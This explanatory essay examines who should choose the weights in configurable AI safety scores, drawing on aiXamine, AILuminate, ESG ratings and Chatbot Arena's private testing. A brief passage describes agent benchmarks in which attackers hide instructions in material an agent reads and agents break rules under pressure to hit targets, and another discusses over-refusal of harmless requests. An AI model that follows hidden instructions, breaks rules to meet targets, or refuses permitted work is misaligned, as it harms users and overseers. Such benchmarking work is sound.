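# Who should choose the weights in a configurable AI safety score

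## What is a configurable safety score, and what has to be chosen?

An AI safety score is a number or grade that sums up how an AI system did on a set of safety tests. One test might count how often a chatbot helps someone who asks for bomb-making instructions, and another might measure how readily it gives away personal data. The score is configurable if someone can change how the results combine, usually by changing how much each test counts towards the total. A hospital and a software company can then rank the same models differently from the same test results.

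Most of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, so researchers can compare systems on the same tasks. For a safety benchmark, an evaluator typically sends a model hundreds or thousands of prompts, and a fixed rule or a second AI model (a "judge") marks each response as acceptable or not. The result is the share of responses marked acceptable.

A composite score combines several such results, its components, into one number. Each component has a weight, meaning its share of the total, and the weights add up to 1. In the simplest version the composite is a weighted sum:

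S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here sᵢ is the result on component i and wᵢ is its weight.

Even with only two components and fixed test results, the choice of weights can decide which model scores higher. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 121 language models. Qwen3.5-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 99.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety training) and 48.4 for privacy. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 51.4 and 91.1. If each component has a weight of 0.5, Qwen leads by 73.95 to 71.25. If privacy has a weight of 0.6 and jailbreak resistance 0.4, GPT-4o leads by 75.2 to 68.8. GPT-4o moves ahead once the privacy weight passes about 0.53.

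### The choices, in order

The components of a safety score have to be chosen before their weights. Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *PatientAgentBench*, a test of health assistants from Amazon, show why this choice matters with two imaginary agents. Both book a patient's appointment without a technical error. One never asks how bad the symptoms are, while the other asks, spots a risky drug interaction and sends the patient to an urgent video consultation. A score based only on workflow accuracy would rate the two agents equally.

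How the tests are grouped also affects how much each one counts. In aiXamine, the score for hallucination (inventing facts) is the plain average of seven tests, while the score for handling unfamiliar styles of text comes from one test. If each group counts for 1/9 of the total, that one test counts for 1/9, and each hallucination test counts for 1/63.

The configuration also has to be chosen. It includes every other setting that affects a result: the model version, the safeguards, the number of attempts, and the judge. Deniz and colleagues sent each prompt once, left the providers' content filters on, and used one general-purpose judge for most tests that did not come with their own. The model version is easy to overlook. They note in an appendix that "GPT-5" on their leaderboard is gpt-5-mini and "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5, both smaller models than the names suggest.

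Results also come in different units, so the evaluator has to convert them to a common scale, and some conversions can mislead. One of aiXamine's privacy tests measures the correlation between the model's judgements and people's, which runs from -1 to 1, and Deniz and colleagues rescale it linearly to run from 0 to 1. A model whose judgements are uncorrelated with people's therefore scores 0.5. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, convert each result to one of five bands, from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent), which is easier to read but treats all results within a band as equal.

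Components with equal weights can still have unequal influence on the ranking, because some spread models out far more than others even on a common scale. Among aiXamine's top 20 models, jailbreak results range from 47.4 to 99.5, while results on unfamiliar text range only from 82.4 to 91.6. If each component has a weight of one ninth, jailbreak results can separate two of these models by nearly 6 points of the total score, and results on unfamiliar text by about 1 point.

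The next choice is the weights. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk score on which higher numbers mean more risk. By default, the likelihood and impact of a failure together get a weight of 0.35. Context of use, the level of governance and the risk left after safeguards get 0.15 each, and technical and environmental exposure get 0.10 each. Organisations may replace these defaults with their own weights.

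Many designers default to equal weights. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that act in the physical world, has 22 adjustable weights, none of them calibrated against data. It defends equal weighting as a neutral default. But equal weighting is less neutral than it sounds, because a topic's share of the score depends on how many components it is divided into. Splitting privacy into two components in a nine-part score raises its share from 11% to 20%.

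The rule of combination decides whether good results can make up for bad ones. A weighted sum, which is a weighted arithmetic mean, lets them do so point for point. A geometric mean multiplies the components, each raised to the power of its weight, so a very low result lowers the total more and a zero anywhere makes the total zero. With equal weights, this shrinks Qwen's lead over GPT-4o in the example above from 2.7 points to about 1 (69.4 to 68.4). A floor is stricter because it sets a minimum on one component that no other result can offset. A floor of 50 on both components would rule out Qwen, which scores 48.4 for privacy, but not GPT-4o, whose lower score is 51.4, for jailbreaks. A floor of 55 would rule out both. Raza and colleagues use this kind of rule for agents, giving any agent with an unsafe-action rate of 20% or more the bottom band for safety, whatever its other safety results.

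The Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard, lets users change how its scores are calculated. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, put each test item to a model in several rewordings and in a simulated work setting. Users can count the average of those results or only the worst. Across 18 models, switching to the worst case lowered scores by 14 to 37 points. A second control brings in capability, on the reasoning that a more capable model is more dangerous when it misbehaves. This control sets the weights in a geometric mean of the safety score and 100 minus a capability score. A model with 80 for safety and 60 for capability would score 80 with the control at zero, 57 at the midpoint and 40 at the far end, where only capability counts.

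Last, someone may set a pass mark for the score or convert it into a grade. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the nonprofit association MLCommons, has a scale that users cannot adjust. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) set five grades in *AILUMINATE*. "Excellent" requires that no more than 0.1% of responses violate the standard. The other four depend on the system's violation rate relative to that of a reference system. "Good", for instance, means a rate between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate. A system could therefore drop a grade without getting worse if the reference system improves.

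### aiXamine's weight profiles

aiXamine, which the Qatar Computing Research Institute runs, puts most of these choices on one website. It groups 46 tests into nine "services", which are its components: adversarial robustness, code security, fairness and bias, hallucination, jailbreak robustness, model and data privacy, robustness to unfamiliar text, over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) and safety alignment. Visitors can rank models with any of six ready-made weight profiles, a weight profile being a full set of weights, one for each component.

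| Profile | What it emphasises |
|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing; every service counts equally |
| Healthcare | Hallucination, privacy, safety alignment |
| Code Assistant | Code security, adversarial robustness, jailbreak robustness |
| Customer Chatbot | Fairness, over-refusal, robustness to unfamiliar text |
| Content Moderator | Safety alignment, jailbreak robustness, over-refusal |
| Research / Open | Privacy, fairness, hallucination |

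Deniz and colleagues describe these weights as "one reasonable instantiation" of priorities that they drew from regulatory and operational guidelines. Users who disagree can build a custom profile, optionally starting from a ready-made one. According to the aiXamine user guide, the numbers they enter are relative, so a service at 2.0 counts twice as much as one at 1.0. The guide's example sets hallucination at 3.0 and code security at 0.3. If the other seven services stay at 1.0, hallucination makes up 29% of the total weight and code security 3%.

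A weight of 0 removes a service from the calculation, so whoever sets the weights can also choose which services count. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, scores 76.3 under the Uniform profile. Setting the weight for privacy, its worst service, to 0 and keeping the others equal raises its score to 79.8.

### Why weights are value judgements

Part of the case for any set of weights is technical. Safety engineers treat risk as a combination of how likely a failure is and how severe its consequences are, and a composite score S can be read the same way. Suppose each component sᵢ is a pass rate, so that 1 − sᵢ is the failure rate. Let eᵢ be how often users put the product in the situation the test covers, and hᵢ the harm one failure does. Expected harm is then the sum of eᵢhᵢ(1 − sᵢ) over all components. If each weight is proportional to eᵢhᵢ, expected harm is a constant times (1 − S), and the model with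 the highest score should do the least harm.

The first of those quantities is a matter of fact, which a deployer can measure by, for example, counting in its logs how often patients ask about drug doses. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) found that two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in implied risk once real-world frequencies are included. The second quantity cannot come from logs alone, because how bad a leaked medical record is compared with a wrong answer about a dose depends on what people care about and who bears the loss.

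Most benchmarks leave that question open. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% of them (166) rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. In a plain pass rate, a rude stereotype and a usable weapon recipe each count as one failure, and only weights can make one count more than the other. AILuminate has no visible weights, but it pools the responses to 1,000 prompts in each of 12 hazard categories, so a violation on a defamation prompt lowers the overall result exactly as much as one on a child sexual exploitation prompt.

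Choosing some weights also means trading one group's interests against another's. Across aiXamine's results, models that resist jailbreaks better tend to refuse more harmless requests (the two scores have a correlation of -0.39). The model listed as "Claude-3.5" scored 99.3 for safety alignment but refused about one in three harmless requests. Whether that makes it a good model depends on how much refusing a patient's harmless question matters compared with blocking an attacker, and more testing can't settle that.

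The formula is also limited because it assumes that failure rates on a test carry over to real use. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score need not halve the actual harm. So even when the person setting the weights has clear values, the score is only a rough measure of harm.

### Who is involved, and what the score is for

If weights reflect values, it matters whose values they are. The developer trains the model. The deployer builds it into a product, such as a hospital's booking assistant. An evaluator runs the tests, a standards body writes common methods for them, and a regulator decides what the law requires. Buyers choose between products. The people affected include patients who talk to the assistant and may never hear of the score. One organisation can hold several of these roles. For example, a hospital is a buyer when it picks a model and a deployer once patients use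 it. The rated party is the developer or deployer whose product the score describes.

Ghosh and colleagues say AILuminate serves developers, firms that build AI into products, standards bodies and policymakers. MLCommons adds purchasers, but neither list includes the people affected.

Any of these parties could set the weights, and whether that is a problem depends on what the score is for. A hospital choosing a model for its own use can put a weight of 0.4 on privacy and zero on code security without anyone else's agreement. If those weights misstate its priorities, the hospital ends up with a worse model for its purposes. A developer that advertises a score of 85 on its own "healthcare profile" is trying to persuade buyers or a regulator. It gains from a high score whether or not the weights match what they care about, so it has a reason to pick weights that raise its score, even if it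 uses the same arithmetic as the hospital.

MLCommons already draws a similar line between private use and publication. Developers can run AILuminate practice tests in-house, but MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid them to publish the results. They may publish an official grade, along with the language, the benchmark version and the date they retrieved it. Anyone who publishes a combination of several official results must cite each one and explain the method, and may not present the total as an official score. The guidelines don't restrict how people combine results in private.

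The purpose of a score needs to be stated because a score made for private use can easily be put to public use. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) offers a small benchmark for diagnosing faults in tests and models, and treats vendor ranking or a general safety score as a new use that would need its own evidence. Raza and colleagues would rather report eight separate results than one total. They provide no default weights, but allow a weighted total for a specific decision if the evaluator declares the weights before scoring and justifies them for that use.

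The line between private and public weights is not perfectly clear. The hospital's weights are private in that it doesn't use them to persuade anyone, but they still affect its patients. If the hospital gives privacy a low weight because leaks do it little harm, the decision is still its own, but much of the harm falls on other people.

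## How much do weights and benchmark selection change the result?

Changing the weights in a safety score rarely makes a weak model score well, but it often changes which strong model ranks first. The choice of tests and how to mark the answers can have a larger effect. Most of the evidence is from 2026, when several groups each scored a fixed set of models in different ways.

### Reweighting aiXamine

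Deniz and colleagues took the 15 models that score highest under aiXamine's Uniform profile and ranked them again under each of the six ready-made profiles. Only the weights changed, not the test results, yet four different models came first across the six profiles.

| Profile | Leader | GPT-5 | Claude-4.5 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | GPT-5 | 1st | 4th | 7th | 9th |
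| Healthcare | Claude-4.5 | 2nd | 1st | 3rd | 15th |
| Code Assistant | GPT-5 | 1st | 2nd | 14th | 5th |
| Customer Chatbot | Gemini 3 | 2nd | 6th | 5th | 11th |
| Content Moderator | GPT-5 | 1st | 2nd | 12th | 6th |
| Research / Open | GPT-4o | 3rd | 5th | 1st | 15th |

On average, a model's best and worst ranks were 6.2 places apart. The models that move most have uneven results. GPT-4o is strong on privacy and weak on jailbreaks, so it ranks first when privacy is weighted heavily and drops to 14th when security is. Qwen3.5-27B has the opposite strengths, so it rises when security is weighted heavily and falls when privacy is. GPT-5 has no very bad result and always stays in the top three.

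Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranges from -1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The average tau between aiXamine's profiles was 0.455, so switching profiles reversed about 27% of the pairs on average.

The labels "GPT-5" and "Claude-4.5" still refer to GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which aiXamine last tested in November 2025. The figures therefore illustrate the arithmetic but don't compare the companies' current models.

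The six profiles might exaggerate the effect of weights, since their designers meant them to differ, so Deniz and colleagues also drew 10,000 weight profiles at random, with every division of the total weight equally likely. Eight models ranked first at least once, but one of the usual top four (GPT-5, Gemini 3, Gemma4-31B and Claude-4.5) ranked first in 82% of the draws. The average tau between the equal-weight ranking and the ranking from a random draw was 0.775.

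That is much higher than 0.455, partly because it covers every model on the site rather than only the best 15. The full list includes models that would rank low under almost any weights, such as a small Llama model whose adversarial robustness fell to 2.6 out of 100 after its makers retrained it on another model's answers. The order changed more near the top, where about a third of the usual top five dropped out in a typical draw. A buyer who only wants to avoid the worst models can therefore use almost any reasonable weights, but the choice between two finalists may depend on the weights.

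### When can weights reverse an order?

With a weighted sum there is a simple rule. Model A's lead over model B is the sum of their differences on each component, each multiplied by its weight:

lead = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ)

If model A scores at least as well as model B on every component, no weights put B ahead, because each component adds at least as much to A's total as to B's. If each model beats the other on at least one component, some weights favour A and others favour B, because the weight-setter can put nearly all the weight on a component where the preferred model wins.

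When a score has many components, the order of two models usually depends on the weights. Among aiXamine's top 15 models, none matches or beats another on all nine services, so different weights could put either model first in any of the 105 possible pairs.

But some reversals need much more unusual weights than others. Suppose the weight-setter changes one component's weight and splits the remaining weight equally among the others. Let G be B's lead on that component and D be A's lead on the average of the others. The two models tie when the component's weight is D / (D + G), and A leads when the weight is lower.

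With equal weights, Claude-4.5 leads GPT-4o by 80.0 to 78.0. The lead comes entirely from jailbreak robustness, where Claude-4.5 scores 98.5 against 51.4, a difference of 47.1 points. On the average of the other eight services, GPT-4o leads by 81.3 to 77.7, or about 3.64 points before rounding. The two models therefore tie when jailbreak robustness has 3.64 / (3.64 + 47.1), or about 7.2%, of the total weight. Equal weighting gives each service 11.1%, and reducing jailbreak robustness to anything below about 7.2% puts GPT-4o ahead. On aiXamine's custom profile page, changing the weight for jailbreak robustness from 1.0 to 0.6 is enough to do this.

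Dropping the service altogether moves GPT-4o from 7th place to 2nd, with a score of 81.3, and Claude-4.5 from 4th to 7th, with 77.7. Gemini 3 replaces GPT-5 in first place.

GPT-120B beats GPT-20B, a smaller OpenAI model that is also open-weight, on eight of the nine services and loses only on over-refusal, by 2.1 points. The same formula gives a tie when over-refusal has 58% of the weight. A deployer could easily defend a weight of 7% on jailbreaks, say for an internal tool that only trusted staff can use, but it is hard to think of a product for which unnecessary refusals should make up 58% of a safety score. Weights could nearly always reverse a ranking, so it is more useful to ask how far they would have to move and whether anyone could justify the result.

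### Which tests go into the score

Leaving a benchmark out of the score is, in one sense, giving it a weight of zero. Selection deserves separate treatment because people rarely see it that way. Readers can look at a list of weights and object to one of them, but the list doesn't show the benchmarks that were left out.

The most direct comparison of the effects of weights and benchmark selection uses capability tests rather than safety tests. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which the AI company Hugging Face averaged six benchmarks for 4,576 models. They first drew 10,000 random sets of weights. The leader changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. The leader changed in 12% of draws when the weights were kept close to equal, and in 63% when one or two benchmarks could take most of the weight. The equal-weight leader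 ranked only 441st on the mathematics benchmark.

They then kept the weights equal and removed benchmarks. Without MMLU-Pro, the new ranking still correlated closely with the original (tau of 0.946), but the top model fell to fourth and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. Keeping four of the six benchmarks gave a tau between 0.764 and 0.943, depending on which four. With three benchmarks they chose for being unlike one another, tau was 0.837 and only five of the original top ten stayed there.

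Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. This seems likely, but the comparison is loose because their figures on weights mostly describe first place, while those on benchmark selection describe the whole ranking.

Sha and Zhao also found that selection matters so much partly because benchmarks overlap. MMLU-Pro and BBH, two of the six, rank models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, so equal weights count the same skill twice. They estimate that the six benchmarks together carry about as much separate information as 1.7 independent ones.

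By contrast, safety tests for AI agents, which are models that can act, for example by sending emails or running code, may hardly agree at all. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. AgentHarm gives the agent harmful tasks to carry out. In AgentDojo and InjecAgent, an attacker's instructions are hidden in the material the agent reads. ODCV-Bench puts the agent under pressure to hit a target and records whether it breaks rules to do so.

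Li and colleagues measured agreement among the four rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, and got 0.10. Four unrelated rankings would give about 0.25 on average, so these show no sign of agreement. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm, with an unsafe score of 0.74, but the safest on AgentDojo, where 40% of attacks on it worked. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.06 on AgentHarm and had the lowest rate of rule-breaking on ODCV-Bench, 12%, but every AgentDojo attack on it worked.

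Li and colleagues don't combine the results into a total, but the eleven models with complete results can be ranked by average score. Claude Opus 4.6 has the safest average across AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench. Adding AgentDojo at equal weight drops it to fourth, behind Qwen 3.5 Plus and two open-weight models from OpenAI.

The W of 0.10 slightly overstates the disagreement between the benchmarks. InjecAgent gave ten of the eleven models a score of exactly zero, so it could barely rank them, and eleven models is a small sample. The disagreement also doesn't necessarily mean that any benchmark is wrong, because refusing a criminal's request and ignoring an instruction hidden in a web page are different abilities. Within AgentDojo, the rankings for banking, Slack, travel and office tasks agreed well (tau between 0.76 and 0.92), which suggests that the benchmark measures something real. But labelling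 a score "agent safety" is misleading if it includes only one of these benchmarks.

### How the answers are marked

Two evaluators who use the same tests and weights can still get different results if they mark the answers differently. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the choice of marking method from the choice of prompts. They used five benchmarks that test whether models go along with harmful requests, all of which draw their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, meaning a judge model with its instructions and scale. Khan and Hadfield-Menell collected answers from 13 open models to all five sets of prompts, then marked every answer with all five scorers.

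The scorers differed in strictness. The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of answers to its prompts unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer, which checks for specific harmful details, marked about 12% of the same answers unsafe.

Overall, swapping scorers changed a model's unsafe rate more (a median standard deviation of 0.155) than swapping prompts did (0.099). The paper calls this suggestive, which is fair because the pattern held for only 8 of the 13 models.

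The rankings changed mostly in the middle. The safest model ranked among the three safest under every combination, and two models altered to remove their refusals stayed near the unsafe end. The three models whose ranks changed most were all tuned for finance or medicine, and one finance model's rank ranged across nine of the 13 places. This is a problem for hospitals and banks, which may well be choosing among such specialised models.

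Even small changes in the judge's instructions can change the result. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve versions of the instructions for a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. The judge then marked six models' answers to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a widely used test of harmful compliance. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version. Two versions that asked for the same kind of analysis gave rates of 13.3% and 33.3%. The first addressed the judge as an expert in AI safety assessment and the second as a seasoned content safety specialist, with other small differences in phrasing.

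The ranking of the six models changed much less than the rates did. The average tau between versions was 0.89, equivalent to less than one swapped pair. A stricter wording tends to raise most models' rates together, so their order mostly stays the same. DeepSeek V3 was always the least safe and MiniMax M2 was nearly always the safest. The swaps were mostly among the other four models, and GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were especially likely to change places.

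A judge that is equally strict with all models is tolerable for comparing them, but not for deciding whether a model meets a pass mark. If a buyer required a harmful rate below 20%, DeepSeek V3 would pass under three of Zhang's twelve versions and fail under nine. Zhang doesn't establish which version is right, because that would require people to mark the disputed answers.

The effect also depends on the subject matter. Rewording the instructions changed the harmful rate for copyright requests by up to 39.6 points, but did not change the rate for harassment because the judge never marked a harassment answer as harmful. Subject matter also made a difference when Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared benchmarks. Their five tests ranked models in similar ways for fraud and adult content, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate. A 20% weight on "privacy" may therefore mean different things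 in two scores that use the word.

Benchmark designers must also decide how to mark an answer that is neither harmful nor a refusal. Small models often produce these by rambling or missing the point. Some benchmarks give such an answer half a mark. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, re-marked the same answers from 16 small models using the alternatives: no marks, a quarter, three quarters, full marks, or leaving the answer out. On HarmBench, where the judge had marked 55% of answers as ambiguous, a model's best and worst ranks were 7.4 places apart on average. On Simple Safety Tests, a set of short and obviously dangerous requests with only 6% ambiguous answers, the average gap was 0.75 places.

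### Components that pull in opposite directions

Some pairs of tests reward opposite behaviour. A test of harmful requests gives marks for refusing, while a test of over-refusal gives marks for answering. In aiXamine's results, models that do better on one tend to do worse on the other.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They analysed the results with item response theory, a method from human exam design that estimates a test-taker's underlying ability from the difficulty of the questions it gets right. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two of the tests that reward refusal, had a correlation of 0.89. Models that scored higher on these two tests tended to score lower on OR-Bench-Hard, a test of over-refusal, with correlations from -0.67 to -0.77. Across all eight benchmarks, three underlying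 abilities, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, accounted for 77% of the differences between models. A single "safety" ability accounted for only 47%.

An average of two opposed tests reveals little about how a model did on either. Suppose a score gives equal weight to a refusal test and an over-refusal test. A model that refuses everything gets 100 on the first and 0 on the second, a model that answers everything gets the reverse, and both score 50. A model that refuses at random half the time also scores about 50. The score can't distinguish these three models, though anyone deploying them would quickly notice the difference.

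Sha and Zhao give a formula for how much such a score can reveal. Put two tests on a common scale, so that each has the same spread, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The sum of the two then has a correlation with each test of

(1 + ρ) / √(2 + 2ρ) = √((1 + ρ) / 2)

Compared with equal weights, any other positive weights make a combined score track one test more closely and the other less. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, so their equally weighted score has a correlation of 0.97 with each test, and almost nothing is lost by combining them. When a refusal test is combined with OR-Bench-Hard, that correlation is between 0.34 and 0.41, so the score is a poor guide to how a model does on either test.

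The correlation between two tests depends on which models are compared. Sha and Zhao found that a mathematics test and a reasoning test had a correlation of -0.64 among 188 well-known models, but about +0.5 among all 4,576 on the leaderboard. The full leaderboard covers a wider range of model sizes, and larger models tend to do better on both tests. Two tests can therefore be positively correlated across the whole market but negatively correlated among the models on a buyer's shortlist.

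Unequal numbers of tests make the problem worse. Five of the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used reward refusing harmful requests, and only one is a plain test of over-refusal. If someone averaged those six with equal weights, a model that refused everything would score 83, with full marks on five and zero on the sixth. It would rank above a model that got 80% on all six. A developer could therefore raise such a score by making its model refuse more requests, whether or not they were harmful.

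Leaving over-refusal out of the score would make this worse, since blanket refusal would then carry no penalty. A minimum score on each component would rule out a model that refuses everything, but it wouldn't settle how to rank the models that pass. Ranking the models on each test and merging the rankings wouldn't avoid the choice either, and Arrow's theorem limits what any rule for merging them can achieve. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting separate results for separate abilities and justifying the weights in any total.

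### What ESG ratings suggest

Investors have used scores of this kind for longer. ESG ratings grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters, such as pollution, working conditions and board independence. Agencies often give the same company quite different grades. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six prominent agencies and sorted their methods into common categories to trace where the disagreement came from.

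Berg and colleagues split the disagreement between ESG ratings into three parts. *ESG Measurement and Impact* (Berg, 2022), a set of slides on the work, defines scope as which attributes the rating includes, measurement as how the agency measures them, and weights as how it adds them up. Berg and colleagues attribute 56% of the disagreement to measurement, 38% to scope and only 6% to weights. Part of the measurement problem was what they call a rater effect, in which an agency's overall opinion of a company affects its scores in particular categories.

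In a safety score, scope corresponds to the selection of tests, and measurement to the prompts, the judge and the other settings. The ESG result is consistent with the AI studies, in which changing the tests or the judge often changed the result more than moderately changing the weights. But those studies used different models and different measures of change, so their figures can't be combined to show how much disagreement comes from scope, measurement and weights. If the ESG pattern carries over, an independent body that fixed only the weights, and let the rated party pick the tests and the judge, would leave most of the potential disagreement unresolved.

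The 6%, however, measures only how much the weights that six agencies actually used contributed to their disagreement. If all six had used the same weights, the figure would have been zero, even if changing those weights could have changed the scores a lot. It therefore doesn't limit how much the result could be changed by someone who sets the weights with a particular company in mind, or by the developer of a model that is weak on jailbreaks, who needs to lower only one weight from 11% to 7%.

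## What does a developer gain by choosing after seeing the results?

A developer that picks components or weights after seeing the results can raise its score without changing its model. Part of the gain is luck, because every test result contains some error and the developer can favour the components where the error helped. The rest comes from emphasising the model's real strengths and leaving out its real weaknesses.

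### How much luck is worth

Suppose a model has a true quality of 75 on each of nine components. Each measured result is 75 plus an independent, normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the components have equal weights, the errors mostly cancel, and the composite score averages 75 with a standard deviation of 5/√9, or about 1.7 points.

Now suppose the developer looks at the nine results and reports only the best. Let Φ(x) be the chance that one error is less than x standard deviations above zero. The chance that all nine are is Φ(x)⁹, so the largest error averages

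∫ x d[Φ(x)⁹] = 1.485 standard deviations

or 1.485 × 5 = 7.4 points. The same method gives an average error of 4.7 points for the second-best result, 2.9 for the third, 1.4 for the fourth and zero for the fifth. The bottom four mirror the top four. If the developer averages its best three results, it gains (7.4 + 4.7 + 2.9) / 3 = 5.0 points.

A rule could require every component to stay in the score and limit each weight to between half and twice an equal share, which here means between 1/18 and 2/9. Giving every component the minimum uses up half the total weight. Raising one component from the minimum to the maximum takes another 1/6, so the remaining half is just enough to raise three. The developer raises its best three, whose errors add up to about 15 points on average. The errors of the other six add up to about −15, because all nine average out to zero. The gain is therefore

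(2/9 × 15) − (1/18 × 15) = 2.5 points

| What the developer reports | Average score | Gain | Gain if errors have a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine, equal weights | 75.0 | 0 | 0 |
| All nine, weights from half to twice an equal share | 77.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Average of the best three | 80.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Best component only | 82.4 | 7.4 | 5.3 |

The last column matters because errors on different components are often correlated. If one lenient judge scores all nine components and raises every result by the same amount, a developer gains nothing from that error by choosing among them. When every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the gain from choosing is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.9 leaves about a third of it. But correlated errors also make the equal-weight score less reliable, because they cancel less. At a correlation of 0.5, its standard deviation rises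 from 1.7 to 3.7 points.

All these gains are proportional to the size of the error. Five points is roughly the sampling error of a test with 75 prompts and a true pass rate of 75%. With 1,000 prompts, the sampling error would be 1.4 points, and reporting the best component would add only 2.0 points. But more prompts would not reduce errors that come from the judge. Zhang's rewordings of one judge's instructions moved a model's harmful rate by 24 points.

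Even a gain of 2.5 points would be enough to lift GPT-4o above Claude-4.5 in aiXamine's equal-weight ranking.

### Real strengths

A developer can gain from choosing the weights after seeing the results, even when those results contain no error. If Alibaba advertised Qwen3.5-27B's jailbreak result on aiXamine as the model's overall safety score, the score would be 23 points higher than under equal weighting, a gain about three times what luck added in the example above. Even if the jailbreak result were accurate, a buyer who took it as a measure of overall safety would be misled, because the model does badly on privacy.

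Retesting can separate the gain from luck from the gain from emphasising real strengths. If someone reruns the tests and keeps the developer's chosen weights, the gain from luck disappears on average, because the new errors won't systematically favour the same components. Qwen's jailbreak result would probably stay high, so its developer could still gain by giving that component more weight, however much an evaluator tested.

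### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented AI case comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that measures how much people like a model's answers rather than how safe the model is. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and a model with a 50-point lead should win about 57%.

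Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers entered several unreleased versions of a model under code names, saw how each did, and made only one public. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. To identify the hidden versions, they collected 5,864 match-ups between January and March 2025 and prompted the models to identify themselves. They attributed models that answered "Llama", for example, to Meta. This method can misattribute some models, but it found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard just before the company released Llama 4, as well as ten from Google, seven from Amazon and none from academic labs. According to the paper's conference version, Meta then made one model public, which took second place.

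Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private variants' scores, so outsiders can't say how much Meta gained. They estimated the possible gain in three ways. The first is a proof that the best of several scores is higher on average than a single score whenever the scores vary. The proof uses the same step as the nine-component calculation but allows any distribution, not just the normal one.

The second is a simulation, for which the paper gives two different results. In its summary of findings, testing ten variants adds about 100 points, but in the main text and an appendix, testing 20 adds about 50. The larger number may be left over from an earlier version, since it is the one the leaderboard's operator criticized.

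The third is a small test on the live site. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them.

The operator, then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the 100-point figure came from a spread of scores the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margin of error, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for.

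With margins of error of about 20 points either way, two identical entries would typically differ by about 12 points, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. This doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that publishes only the higher score still benefits from the chance difference.

Singh and colleagues and LMArena are closer on how much a developer can gain from luck than their headline figures suggest. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. For the best of 50 identical variants, Singh and colleagues estimate a gain of 17.7 points with the approximation 6.3 × √(2 ln 50). This overestimates the gain. The exact average for the best of 50 normal errors is about 14 points, which is not far from LMArena's 11.

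The larger figures depend on how much the variants really differ. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the approximation gives a gain of about 56 points, but about nine tenths of that gain reflects voters' real preference for the chosen variant. LMArena is right that finding the best variant is a legitimate use of a test. Singh and colleagues are also right that this part of the gain lasts and that a rival with one entry doesn't get it.

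The benefit to the public also depends on whether the developer releases the winning variant. Willison (2025) quotes the operator as saying that Meta "should have made it clearer" that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to please human voters. The operator then added the publicly available version separately.

Some of the rules have changed since. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks a score that includes votes from before a model's release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that lists a model shortly before its release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. Both rules help, but if the early votes still count, adding an equal number of new ones only halves the part of the score that is due to luck.

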